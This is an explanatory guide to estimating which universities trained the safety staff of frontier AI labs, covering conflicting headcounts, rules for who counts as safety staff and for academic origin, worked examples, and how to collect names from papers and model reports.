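# How to estimate where frontier AI labs' safety researchers trained

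## What is being estimated and which records exist

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each employs safety staff, people whose main work is to make the models safe or to measure how dangerous they are. None of the three publishes a full list of its safety staff or of the universities where they studied. Any estimate of which universities trained them has to draw on papers, team pages, online profiles and dissertations, and will have gaps.

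The quantity to estimate is the share of safety staff at named labs on a given date who trained at a given university.

share = (safety staff on that date who trained at the university) ÷ (all safety staff on that date)

Choosing the labs is the easiest step. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a database copy of the state's law on frontier AI, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a "large frontier developer" as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Outsiders often cannot check how much computing power a company used, so it is usually simpler to list the labs by name.

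The date of the count matters because researchers move between labs. Fortune (2025) reported that Jan Leike, a well-known safety researcher, had left OpenAI for Anthropic the year before. After that move, he and the university where he trained count toward Anthropic's fraction instead of OpenAI's, though a count that pools the labs stays the same. Fortune also wrote that Google DeepMind was reportedly holding some AI researchers to noncompete clauses of six to twelve months. A researcher sitting out such a clause may have stopped work at one lab without yet appearing at another.

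### The bottom of the fraction: who the safety staff are

Job advertisements give the plainest account of what safety staff do. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment* describes experiments on whether models follow human intent, including in adversarial situations, and work on "scalable oversight", or ways for people to supervise systems whose output they cannot easily check. OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* is for a separate team, Preparedness, which tracks dangerous capabilities and builds safeguards against them. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* lists topics including assessing models before release and deliberately creating misaligned models to study how alignment fails. Anthropic also includes work on the persona of its assistant, Claude, among its alignment team's tasks, though this work is close to ordinary product development.

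The denominator, the total number of safety researchers, is easy to count at a small organisation. ARC, the Alignment Research Center, is a nonprofit that names its five full-time researchers on its website. A frontier lab is much harder to count from outside, partly because people outside the teams with "safety" in their names also do safety work. MATS Research, which runs a fellowship for new AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It found that frontier companies separate safety research from implementation, which means getting a safety method to work in a product, and that they fill implementation posts largely from their existing engineers. Someone hired years ago to work on infrastructure may now do safety work full time without having written a paper about it.

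Safety researchers at Google DeepMind are hard to identify by team or job title. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) wrote that their AGI Safety and Alignment Team did much of the company's work on severe risks from frontier models two years earlier, but that a "huge number of teams across Google" shared this work by July 2026. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) described the role on their own team as "member of technical staff", which doesn't mention safety.

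Publications leave people out too. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found 80 relevant papers from the three labs between January 2022 and July 2024. They warned that companies may hold work back because it would help competitors or attackers, or because nobody wanted to write it up. For example, Shah and Farquhar report that one group currently puts most of its effort into experiments on "debate", in which AI systems argue against each other to help a weaker judge, but had not yet published that work.

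The count can also be too high. In early 2025, Google DeepMind said its safety team had supervised about 50 outside researchers over the previous year, resulting in about 25 papers. Around ten team members did most of this mentoring. Counting everyone named on those papers as staff would add people who never worked at the lab, many of them perhaps still students, and inflate the totals for their universities. Unsurprisingly, published headcounts of safety staff disagree, and *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) offers only "a rough estimate".

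### The top of the fraction: what training means

A doctorate, or PhD, is the highest degree that universities grant. It usually takes three to six years, most of which the student spends doing original research and writing it up as a dissertation. The adviser, called a supervisor in Britain, is the academic who guides that research. A postdoctoral position, or postdoc, is a temporary research job that provides further training but no degree. Some people take one after the doctorate, often at another university.

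Real careers fit these categories loosely. Nonlinear, an AI safety organisation, published interviews with eleven people in the field, several of whom are hard to classify. Vael Gates entered a neuroscience PhD programme at the University of California, Berkeley, and went on to a postdoc at Stanford, so a count by doctorate would credit Berkeley and a count by most recent university would credit Stanford. Alex Turner changed supervisor partway through a PhD to work on safety, but stayed at the same university. William Saunders began a PhD in machine learning, left before writing a thesis, and later joined OpenAI's alignment team. A count by doctorate would leave Saunders out.

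The labs probably employ many more people without doctorates, because they do not require one. OpenAI asks alignment researchers for a PhD "or equivalent experience" and applicants for its advertised Preparedness role for a "Ph.D. or other degree". Anthropic requires a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, and tells applicants that they need no formal credentials. In its 2025 hiring round, Google DeepMind did not expect engineers to have a PhD, and would hire research scientists without one if they could show comparable skill. An estimator can keep people without doctorates in the denominator, drop them, or credit their bachelor's or master's university, and each choice gives a different share.

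The estimator will also be unable to establish where some people studied. Suppose a roster (a list of names believed to be safety staff) has 100 people, of whom 15 hold doctorates from one university and 25 have left no public trace of their education. That university's share of the roster is between 15% and 40%. Now suppose there are 50 more safety staff whose names appear in no public record. The university then trained between 15 and 90 of the 150 staff, or 10% to 60%. The extremes are very unlikely, since the people whose education is unknown will not all have gone to the same place, but the names already collected can't rule them out. Narrowing the range requires some evidence about the people whose education is unknown.

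### The records

Most of the evidence comes from seven kinds of record. Labs usually release a new model with a report or "system card" that describes how they tested it, and some of these documents include contributor lists, which credit the people involved and sometimes give their roles. The alumni lists in the last row come from university research groups and fellowships.

| Record | Current employer | Safety role | Degree | Adviser | Who tends to be missing |
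|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author lists on papers | Employer at publication | Only as a guess from the topic | No | No | Staff whose work stays unpublished |
| Contributor lists in model reports | Usually, at release | Sometimes | No | No | Staff who did not work on that model |
| Team announcements | Yes, on the day of posting | Yes | Rarely | No | Later joiners; teams that announce nothing |
| Public profiles and CVs | Yes, if the owner keeps it current | Sometimes; many titles are generic | Usually | Sometimes, on academic CVs | People with no profile, or a private one |
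| Publication databases | Affiliation on the latest paper | No | No; early affiliations give a hint | No; early co-authors give a hint | People who publish little |
| Dissertations | No | No | Yes | Usually | People who never finished, or never began, a doctorate |
| Alumni lists | Sometimes, often only the first job | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes, if a research group keeps the list | Alumni who lost touch or left the field |

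Public profiles come closest to giving a person's employer, role and degree in one place. With any other record, the estimator has to match a document that gives the employer and role to one that gives the degree, often with only the person's name to link them.

The current-employer column is somewhat unreliable because each entry reflects a particular date, often an old one. PARAT, a database of companies' AI activity, puts OpenAI's AI workforce at about 171 people, alongside patent figures that stop at 2020.

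An author's affiliation, the institution printed beside their name, is where they worked or studied when the paper came out, which may not be where they trained. *What holds AI safety together?*, a project by social science PhD students, mapped co-authorship across 200 safety papers and 1,815 authors and found elite universities at the centre of the network. The map doesn't show where those authors trained, since a professor at Stanford may have a doctorate from anywhere. In the discussion under the project's post, the students added that people on fellowships may list their graduate programme as their affiliation, which credits the university with work done elsewhere.

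Alumni lists tend to over-represent successful alumni. MATS received 123 responses to its 2025 survey of former fellows, and the analysis describes the survey as "heavily skewed toward engaged/successful alumni". If fellows who reached a frontier lab were more likely to respond than those who did not, the survey will overstate how often the programme leads to a lab job.

### Backward and forward tracing

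An estimator can work through these records in two directions. Backward tracing starts from the lab and looks for each person's education. For example, Anthropic's announcement of its Safeguards Research Team named the leader, Mrinank Sharma, and nine members, which establishes the employer and safety role of ten people. The estimator then searches for each person's dissertation or CV and records the university, or leaves a blank if the search fails. People with blanks still count in the denominator.

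Forward tracing starts with a university and looks for where its graduates went. An anonymous online directory of AI researchers lists three people on its *Australian National University* page. One is Jan Leike, whom it lists under OpenAI, although according to the biography below his name he leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic. Another, listed under the Chinese company ByteDance, is a PhD student at Monash University who works on computer vision. An estimator who copied the page would credit the Australian National University with one safety researcher at the wrong lab and one person who doesn't work in safety and doesn't yet have a doctorate.

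Backward tracing is the better basis for estimating a university's share because its roster supplies the denominator, but it misses anyone who isn't on that roster. Forward tracing can find some of those people, such as an engineer whom no paper or announcement names but whose old research group lists the new job. On its own, though, it produces only a count for one university. It also finds more people from universities whose groups keep good alumni pages. If an estimator searches Berkeley's pages thoroughly and Toronto's hardly at all, and adds every find to the roster, Berkeley's share rises simply because its pages were searched more. Forward tracing therefore has to cover many universities with about equal effort, or serve only as a check on how many people the roster missed.

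### Who wants the answer

Students choosing a doctoral programme are the most obvious audience for an estimate of where safety researchers trained. They can already consult lists of possible advisers and their universities, such as *Potential PhD Supervisors, AI Alignment / Safety* from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The estimate would add information about where graduates ended up. Students also need to know the size of each programme, because a big department can supply a large share of the labs' safety staff while sending them only a small fraction of its graduates.

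Funders want to know which programmes produce people whom the labs hire. Delaney and colleagues argue that funders who ignore what the companies are already researching may pay to duplicate that work. Similarly, funding for training may do more where the labs do not already recruit. But safety organisations told MATS Research in interviews that having worked with a candidate, or trusting someone who had, counted for more than credentials or even publications. A university's high share may therefore be due to a nearby fellowship or to two or three well-connected advisers.

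Universities can use a high figure to attract students or argue for new posts, so they also have a motive to prefer whichever definition makes them look best. Critics, by contrast, worry that a few elite departments supply most of the people who judge whether powerful AI is safe. Briefly's *New ranking*, a news summary, raises the same concern about OpenAI's workforce as a whole. Testing it requires a baseline to compare the labs with. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) provides one, reporting that public universities train most of the people who earn AI-relevant PhDs in the United States and that non-citizens make up nearly half of those graduates. If safety staff came overwhelmingly from private universities, they would differ substantially from that pool.

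No published study appears to show where safety staff in particular trained. Some sources cover whole companies, such as the rankings of OpenAI employees' universities and a study of researchers at the Chinese lab DeepSeek. The White House report covers AI graduates in general. The rest cover small groups, and Nonlinear says its eleven interviewees are not a random sample. The broader figures can't simply be applied to safety staff. A commenter on the Nonlinear interviews, who had surveyed Anthropic's technical staff some years earlier, reported that none of them had a PhD in machine learning at the time, although an outsider would most likely have guessed that field.

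## Deciding who counts as safety staff and what counts as academic origin

Two outsiders have published counts of safety staff at the frontier labs, and their totals differ by hundreds of people. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a LessWrong post, puts technical safety staff at 40 for Anthropic, 30 for Google DeepMind and 15 for OpenAI, 85 in all. In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson counted about 373 people working full time on safety at those three labs and xAI, according to *Safety's rounding error*, a summary on the news-curation site Mentat. Mentat also gives reported figures of about 200 for OpenAI and two or three for xAI. If those figures are part of Olson's count, Anthropic and DeepMind together have about 170.

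Growth between the two counts explains little of this gap. McAleese estimated that technical safety staff across the field were increasing by 21% a year, which would take OpenAI from 15 people to 18. Even if OpenAI had doubled its safety staff, it would have had only 30. Most of the gap probably comes from differences in whom McAleese and Olson counted.

### How the two headcounts came about

McAleese explained the method in replies to readers. For each organisation, McAleese looked at the team page, LinkedIn, and the organisation's output and who had worked on it, then made "an intuitive guess". For the big labs, McAleese also considered research agendas and publications. McAleese included teams that work full time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The estimates are in full-time equivalents, so two half-time employees count as one.

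Governance staff appear in a separate table, which lists ten each for OpenAI and DeepMind. Adding them would raise OpenAI's figure from 15 to 25 and DeepMind's from 30 to 40. Anthropic's would stay at 40 only because the table has no entry for it.

Several readers thought the lab figures were too low. One put DeepMind's safety team at "40+ people now". Another was surprised by how few people McAleese had counted at Anthropic and DeepMind, and asked for the criteria. McAleese conceded that the figures could be underestimates, since both labs had grown quickly. McAleese also pointed out that counting only full-time teams leaves out staff who work on safety some of the time, and that there may be many of them.

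Another reader objected that McAleese's estimates for past years had risen. In 2022 McAleese estimated that there were fewer than 50 technical safety researchers in 2016, but the 2025 version raised that figure to more than 100. The reader reasoned that McAleese kept discovering people who had been in the field for years, so the true 2025 figure might be 50% to 100% higher than the published one. McAleese replied that the new version covered more organisations and was calculated as if each had had its present staff since its founding. DeepMind is therefore counted as having 30 safety staff in 2010, the year it began. This method inflates the early years but doesn't affect the 2025 count, so the reader's correction is probably too large. Even doubling 85 gives only 170, less than half of Olson's total.

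An ordinary data error had a much smaller effect than the difference between the two counts for OpenAI, one of which is roughly 13 times higher than the other. A reader spotted that the dataset listed Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, twice, with 10 staff in one row and 40 in the other. McAleese agreed to remove the duplicate, and the corrected total for the field is 604. Leaving the larger row in would have raised that total by about 7%.

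Nobody outside Bloomberg can check Olson's figure in the same way. Olson describes the jobs as "safety-oriented roles", and the full column is behind a paywall. Mentat notes that the counting method is undisclosed and that "safety role" is undefined, although alignment research, policy, trust and safety (dealing with abuse of a product) and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) are different jobs. The 373 is therefore a second-hand number of unknown scope. It suggests how large the group can be under a broad definition, but an estimator can't build a roster from it.

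Some definitions are narrower than "safety". Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported a former researcher's claim that nearly half of the company's "AGI safety" staff had left by August 2024. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can do, and the staff who work on its dangers are only some of a lab's safety staff. Those departures would have removed or replaced almost half the names on a roster limited to AGI safety, but a much smaller share of a broader roster of 200.

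A wider definition of safety staff changes a university's share only if the people it adds studied in different places from those already counted. This can happen when the wider definition changes the mix of labs. OpenAI supplies 15 of McAleese's 85 people, or 18%, but about 54% of the total if it has 200 of roughly 370, as in Olson's numbers. Suppose a university trained 20% of the safety staff at OpenAI and 5% at each of the other two labs. Its share of the pooled staff would be about 8% with McAleese's numbers and 13% with Olson's, even though its share at each lab is the same. Reporting each lab separately before pooling them shows that the difference comes from the mix of labs.

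### Three rules for membership

An estimate needs a rule for who counts as safety staff that gives the same names when different people apply it to the same records. The main options are membership of a named safety team, authorship of safety papers, and a self-described safety role.

The named-team rule counts everyone on a team that the lab presents as a safety team, whatever their job. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, had left. Under this rule, Robinson belongs on a roster for any date before the departure, but might not under a rule limited to technical researchers. The named-team rule excludes people who do safety work on other teams, so it is a poor fit for DeepMind, where safety work has spread across many teams. The estimator also has to decide which teams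 qualify, and including trust and safety, for example, could add dozens of people.

The authorship rule counts lab employees on any team who have written safety papers. At Anthropic, this would include many engineers, since the company's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, states that all of its papers have engineers among their authors, often as first author. The rule leaves out people who don't publish, such as many who work on policy or run safeguards day to day.

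Authorship also depends on what each lab publishes. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a statistical comparison of the labs' output, used an index of papers for DeepMind but blog posts for OpenAI and Anthropic. Its author warned that these sources are not equivalent, and that OpenAI seemed to have a higher standard for blog posts than Anthropic. Anyone who took names from the same pages would find more safety staff at whichever lab posted more freely.

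The authorship rule also needs a time window, because a single paper from 2022 is weak evidence of what its author does in 2026. It should require proof of employment too, since some co-authors are outside fellows.

Under the self-description rule, people count if they describe their work as safety, for example on a profile or personal website. This can catch staff whom the other two rules miss. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in Fortune that Holden Karnofsky had joined Anthropic in January 2025 to help craft its safety strategy. The company had not announced the hire, and a spokesperson described Karnofsky only as a member of the "technical staff". An estimator would be unlikely to find Karnofsky through a team announcement or a research paper, but might through a LinkedIn profile that mentioned safety. The rule does not count employees who give only a generic job title or have no profile.

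Classifying people by self-description can also exclude some whom others would count. Nonlinear's interview collection *How to become an AI safety researcher* features eleven people, including Vael Gates. Gates told the interviewer that they should not be considered a safety researcher and expected to work on building up the field instead.

The choice between these rules can double a university's share. For example, a lab might have 20 people on its safety team, 12 of whom publish safety papers, and four engineers on other teams who also co-write them. Suppose one university trained two of the 12, one of the other eight and three of the four engineers. Its share is 3 of 20 (15%) under the named-team rule and 5 of 16 (31%) under the authorship rule. If everyone who meets either rule is counted, the share is 6 of 24 (25%).

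The practical approach is to record which of the rules each person meets, so that the estimator can calculate the share under each rule without collecting more data. Where a lab publicly lists its teams, the named-team rule is the best default because it relies on the lab's own statement and includes people who never publish papers. For DeepMind, the estimator needs to use at least one other rule alongside it.

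### Five rules for academic origin

The completed-doctorate rule credits the university that granted the degree. It is the easiest rule to verify, because there is normally a dissertation to check, and it usually gives one answer per person. But it gives no origin for staff without doctorates, who are a large part of the workforce. According to Anthropic's careers page, about half of its technical staff have PhDs, and plenty of colleagues never went to college. People who never attended a university have no academic origin under any rule. The estimator should enter them as "none" and keep them separate from people whose education could not be established, since more research may still find a university for the second group.

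If any doctoral study counts as academic origin, the estimate will include people who dropped out of a PhD. They are common enough in AI safety that Nonlinear's post repeats a joke that dropping out of a PhD is the qualification for the job. Three of the post's eleven interviewees, including William Saunders, had dropped out, and almost all the others had finished a PhD or were working on one.

A commenter on the post suspected that this was unusually high and checked three safety organisations, mostly through their websites and LinkedIn. The commenter found that one in eight research staff at Redwood Research had started a PhD, whether or not they finished, compared with five in eleven at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and half at ARC. None of these is a frontier lab, but the spread suggests that the proportion has to be measured for each employer.

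Unfinished doctorates are harder to find than finished ones because there is no dissertation to search for. The evidence is usually a line on a CV, which the researcher may leave out, or an affiliation on an early paper. A count of "any doctoral study" will therefore miss some people who didn't finish. It also needs a minimum period of study, perhaps one year, so that a university does not get full credit for someone who left after a few weeks.

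The last-university rule assigns each person to the last university where they studied or worked before joining the lab, even if they held other jobs in between. For someone who went straight from a doctorate to a lab, it gives the same answer as the completed-doctorate rule. For a former postdoc, it gives the place of the postdoc, and for a former professor, it gives an employer that may have had no part in their training. The rule is useful for showing where labs recruit, but less useful to a student who wants to know which doctoral programmes lead to safety jobs.

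The first-degree rule credits the university that granted the bachelor's degree. It covers nearly everyone who went to university, including the engineers whom the completed-doctorate rule leaves out. Rankings in other fields use it. Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *PitchBook’s 2026 Top Universities, Ranked By Number Of Undergrad Startup Founders* reports 2,380 founders for Berkeley, 1,997 for Stanford and 1,697 for Harvard. Because these are head counts, they favor large universities. Another drawback for safety staff is that a bachelor's degree may be in a different subject and come a decade before any safety work.

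The fifth rule credits the adviser's research group instead of the whole university. It comes closest to showing who taught a person to do research, and it can distinguish a university with one productive group from a university with ten. If a person changed supervisor during the PhD, as Alex Turner did, whoever makes the estimate has to choose which group to credit. Groups also host interns and visitors. In 2018 Turner spent a few months as an intern at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI while enrolled in a PhD elsewhere, and Berkeley would get credit for that unless the rule covers only students the adviser formally supervised.

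### A worked example with ten people

Suppose a roster has ten people. Six hold doctorates, two from Berkeley and four from other universities, and one of those four was later a postdoc at Berkeley. A seventh person left a Berkeley doctorate unfinished. The other three have only first degrees, one of them from Berkeley. Nobody has any other tie to Berkeley.

| What counts as a Berkeley origin | Who is in the denominator | Berkeley's share |
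|---|---|---|
| Completed doctorate | All staff | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Completed doctorate | Doctorate holders | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| Any doctoral study | Everyone who began a doctorate | 3 of 7 (43%) |
| Any tie, including a postdoc or first degree | All staff | 5 of 10 (50%) |

Berkeley's share ranges from 20% to 50% depending on the definitions, even though the estimator has everyone's education right. Someone advertising Berkeley could truthfully write that half of the lab's safety staff "came from" there, and a rival could truthfully use the lower figure.

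Data errors matter less than the choice of definition, and the difference grows with the size of the roster. If the estimator mistakenly credits one of the two Berkeley doctorates to Stanford, Berkeley's share of all staff falls from 20% to 10%. On a roster of 100 people with the same proportions, one such mistake moves the share by one percentage point, while the definitions that give the lowest and highest shares still differ by 30 points. Only errors that repeat in the same direction, such as missing most people from one kind of background, can have an effect that large.

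The first two rows of the table differ only in their denominators, and a simple formula connects them:

share of all staff = share of doctorate holders × proportion of staff with doctorates

In the example, 33% × 60% = 20%. Similarly, if half of a lab's staff have doctorates and one university granted a third of those doctorates, that university trained a sixth of the staff at doctoral level. A reader who sees only the one-third figure may take it for a share of all staff, so an estimate should always state its denominator beside the percentage.

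The example also shows why comparisons between labs need to use the same rule for each. If one estimate is 33% for Anthropic among doctorate holders and another is 20% for OpenAI among all staff, the two labs' staff may still have the same mix of academic backgrounds.

### Postdocs, two universities and fellowships

Whether to count a postdoc depends on the question. A postdoc may have been the first safety training for someone who moved into the field after the doctorate, but universities hire postdocs partly for what they can already do. An estimate of which doctoral programmes safety staff attended should leave postdocs out, but an estimate of which universities had any part in training those staff should include them.

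If postdocs count, some people have two universities, and the estimator has to choose between full and fractional credit. Full credit counts the Berkeley postdoc in the ten-person example once for Berkeley and once for the university that granted the doctorate. Berkeley gets 5 of 10 (50%), but the universities' shares add up to 110% because there are eleven credits for ten people. Fractional credit splits the person equally between the two universities, so Berkeley gets 4.5 of 10 (45%) and the shares add up to 100%.

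Fractional credit shrinks quickly when a researcher has trained at several universities. Vael Gates took a master's degree at Cambridge, then a PhD at Berkeley and a postdoc at Stanford. Full credit for every stage would add one person to each university's count, while fractional credit would add a third. The estimator could also weight each university by the years spent there, but public profiles often have missing or rounded dates, and a year of a master's course is not obviously worth the same as a year of a doctorate.

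Full credit suits a question about one university, such as how many safety staff have studied or trained at Stanford. Fractional credit is better for comparing universities, because it doesn't count people with long academic careers several times. With either method, the estimator should decide in advance which academic stages earn credit. Adding postdocs only for universities whose alumni pages mention them would make the search uneven again.

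Fellowships need their own column, separate from degrees. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 people who run organisations working on AI safety gave advice on how applicants could build their skills. Several named BlueDot courses, the Talos Fellowship, MATS, fellowships at the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship and the Pivotal fellowship. These programmes may shape a person's safety work more than a degree in another subject did, but they don't grant degrees. Crediting them to a nearby university would therefore create a false academic origin, as would counting ERA:AI fellows as Cambridge graduates because the fellowship has "Cambridge" in its name.

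A separate column for fellowships also shows how they overlap with universities. If most of a university's graduates at a lab went through the same fellowship, the fellowship may explain part of the university's high share. The estimator can't see this if the roster lists only one origin per person.

### Doctorates outside computer science

A rule about degrees also has to specify which subjects to search. A search limited to computer science would have missed every doctorate in the earliest figures for a frontier lab. The commenter who found no machine learning PhDs among Anthropic's early technical staff reported that 12 of the 24 people surveyed had doctorates: nine in physics, two in philosophy and one in biology. Among the 12 without doctorates, computer science was the most common subject, and one person had only a GED, the American certificate of high-school equivalency.

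A search limited to computer science doctorates would have found none of the 12, and adding mathematics and engineering would not have helped. The estimator might then have recorded all 12 people as having no doctorate, which would have made every university's share zero. The true share for a university that had trained three of the nine physicists would have been a quarter.

The survey is old, it covered all technical staff, not just safety staff, and its author thought Anthropic was unusual and would not generalise well. The company had already hired two people with machine learning PhDs by the time of the comment. But Anthropic still states on its careers page that about half of its technical staff had no machine learning experience when they joined. Ramana Kumar, another of Nonlinear's interviewees, joined DeepMind's safety team after a PhD on formal verification, which uses mathematical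 proof to check that software behaves correctly. Formal verification is part of computer science, but a search for AI dissertations would probably miss his. It is safer to search for each person by name across all departments, and to use the subject only to tell apart people who share a name.

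## Collecting names from papers, and what selective publication leaves out

Research papers are a good first source of names because they are public and dated, and most list an employer for each author. But a lab decides what its staff may publish, so even a thorough search can miss someone who works on a confidential project.

Collecting names from papers takes five steps: choosing the papers, extracting the authors, separating lab staff from outside co-authors and fellows, dating each affiliation, and removing duplicates. Choosing the papers is the hardest step, but its difficulties are easier to see after working through the other four on a real paper.

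### From five authors to three employees

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a direction in language models' internal activity that tracks how closely a model keeps to its usual assistant character. They reduced the rate of harmful or bizarre replies by keeping the activity within a normal range along that direction. Most authorship rules would count this as a safety paper, and it has five authors.

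| Author | Printed affiliation | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Christina Lu | MATS; Anthropic Fellows Program; University of Oxford | Fellow |
| Jack Gallagher | Anthropic | Staff |
| Jonathan Michala | MATS | Fellow |
| Kyle Fish | Anthropic | Staff |
| Jack Lindsey | Anthropic | Staff |

Christina Lu is the hardest of the five to classify. One of the three affiliations includes the word "Anthropic", so a program searching for the company's name would count Lu as an employee. But that affiliation is a fellowship, and Lu's contact address in the paper is at Oxford. The safest entry is "fellow in January 2026", with a note to check later whether Anthropic hired Lu. If all five authors were counted as staff and the printed university was recorded as the place Lu trained, Oxford would have one name in five before anyone had looked up where the other four studied.

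Affiliations don't show what each author did, which matters if the estimator wants to count only people whose main job is safety. Some papers include a contributions statement, which helps. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of how to interpret the internal activity of the model Claude 3 Sonnet, has 26 authors, all at Anthropic, and an appendix that lists their contributions by role. But these statements cover only one project. An engineer credited with infrastructure might be a permanent member of the interpretability team or someone from another team who helped for a few weeks.

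The same paper is easy to misdate. Anthropic published it on 21 May 2024, but it didn't appear on a preprint server, where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review, until May 2026. A program that used the server's date would place all 26 authors at Anthropic two years too late. People also change jobs between doing the work and publishing it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a scoring of AI companies published in December 2025, states in a footnote that Kevin Klyman had started a job at Google in October. Few papers include such a note. The roster should therefore include a date with each affiliation, such as "at Anthropic, May 2024".

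In *What holds AI safety together?*, fewer than 10% of the 1,815 authors had more than one affiliation across the 200 papers, and most of those had switched in mid-career. This share may understate how often researchers move, because an author with only one paper in the collection has little chance to show a move.

The last step is to remove duplicates. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), a single-author paper, tested whether Claude models can notice changes to their own internal states. Together with the papers on personas and on features, it gives 32 author entries. Dropping the two fellows leaves 30, and Jack Lindsey accounts for three of those, so the papers name 28 different employees. For a roster dated January 2026, these papers provide up-to-date evidence only for Lindsey, Gallagher and Fish, so the estimator would have to check whether the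 other 25 were still at Anthropic.

### Model reports and their long lists

The reports that labs release with new models have much longer lists of names than research papers do, but they often don't give roles. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (Agarwal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) lists OpenAI's contributors alphabetically by surname. Sam Altman, the chief executive, appears among the researchers, as does a David Robinson, presumably the one who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team. A search limited to research papers might miss Robinson, but a reader who didn't recognize the names couldn't tell from the model card that he belongs on a list of safety staff and Altman doesn't.

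Google's lists vary in detail. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Aagnes, Abdelhamed and colleagues, 2026) has one long alphabetical list that includes Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Knutsen, Prutianova and colleagues, 2026) sorts people into groups that include core contributors, contributors, leads and sponsors, and Hassabis is one of ten sponsors. Daniele Calandriello appears without a role in the Gemma 4 list and as a workstream lead in the DiffusionGemma list, so comparing reports can supply some missing roles. But "workstream lead" and "sponsor" describe how much responsibility someone had for the model, not whether they tested it for dangerous capabilities or made it faster.

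Adding a whole contributor list to the roster can hide a university's share of the safety staff. Suppose a report names 150 people, 20 of whom are safety staff. A university trained five of those 20 (25%) and 13 of the other 130 (10%). Its share of the full list is 18 of 150, or 12%, which is roughly its share of the company's technical workforce. That would be the right figure for a study of all of a company's researchers, which people have done with DeepSeek's contributor lists. For a safety roster, a contributor list is more useful for confirming that a person found elsewhere worked at the lab when the model came out.

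Long lists also make matching by name riskier. The gpt-oss list includes a Chris Lu at OpenAI, and a program that treats "Chris" as short for "Christina" would merge that person with the Oxford fellow on the persona paper. *Seed1.8 Model Card* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a report on a ByteDance model, lists Aoxue Zhang twice and Di Wu twice. These could be typing errors or different people who share a name, and in the second case deleting the repeats would lose real people. According to the report, some of the names are aliases used inside the company. Searching for a dissertation under an alias will fail or find a stranger's.

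### Choosing which papers to read

Hardly anyone has searched for papers to build a staff roster, so the available methods come from studies with other aims. Delaney and colleagues searched the websites of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI by hand to find out which safety topics the companies were working on. They also used a program to search a preprint server for papers with safety terms in the title and a first author from one of the three companies. They then judged each paper's relevance from its title and abstract, reading further if they were unsure.

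Requiring the first author to work at a lab makes sense for measuring what labs produce, but it misses some lab employees. The persona paper's first author is a fellow, and the three employees are listed later. The title also has no obvious safety term. A similar program running today would probably skip the paper for both reasons, and the estimator would then find those three names only through Anthropic's website. For a roster, it is better to accept a paper if any author gives a lab affiliation, and to deal with the extra outsiders afterwards.

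Programs can also fail without anyone noticing. Delaney and colleagues left some relevant papers out of the first version of their review because of a fault in their code, and they issued a correction in September 2024. An estimator can guard against this by listing a dozen papers the search should find, from different labs and years, and checking that it finds them.

For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI by five companies and six American universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025. They then used OpenAI's o3-mini to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 of them corporate. This method covers far more papers than a person could read, and can identify a safety paper with an unusual title. It also includes more people who mainly work on something else, because the study counted research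 on making released products reliable.

OpenAlex, the publication database that Strauss and colleagues used, held no papers from Anthropic, so they took Anthropic's and OpenAI's research from the companies' websites, partly using the list that Delaney and colleagues had compiled. The two studies therefore overlap, so a person's absence from both is weak evidence that they have published nothing. Strauss and colleagues also filtered the database by searching titles and abstracts for terms such as "language model" and "transformer", which could easily miss a safety paper about robots.

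Strauss and colleagues measured each institution's output by crediting it with its fraction of a paper's authors. By that method, Anthropic would get three fifths of the persona paper if the fellows did not count as its own, but a roster needs the three authors' names. Strauss and colleagues also gave every author a single affiliation, choosing one of their eleven institutions whenever the author listed one. Oxford was not among the six universities they included, so a roster that followed this rule would count as an OpenAI employee any visiting student who listed both Oxford and OpenAI.

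#### The Columbia corpus and its critics

*What holds AI safety together?*, a study by students at Columbia University, uses 200 papers that the students chose by hand. They started with landmark papers from 2015 to 2025, then added others they found through X, the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and well-known researchers' Google Scholar pages. They checked their selection against four expert reading lists, including one for a Harvard course by Boaz Barak, whose name is also on OpenAI's gpt-oss list. The final selection covers 363 institutions. The students published the full list of papers and asked readers what was missing.

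Several readers thought 200 papers were too few. One said that the MATS fellowship alone had contributed to about 185 papers, and estimated that adding the papers listed by similar programmes would bring the total to 400 or 500. Another suggested including everything that could count as safety and seeing whether the results changed. The students agreed that this was an important check and planned to do it eventually. They had considered using keywords from the start, but worried that these would misrepresent a field whose researchers come from many disciplines.

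One reader raised a further objection, that the corpus reflects what certain forums and teachers regard as the canon. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, one of the included papers, has about 5,000 citing papers on Google Scholar, which the reader noted is a far larger and probably different population. The students replied that any hand-picked sample reflects the opinions of whoever picks it, so they had asked for suggestions. They had considered following citations but found them hard to interpret, because newer papers have had less time to collect any and people also cite work they disagree with.

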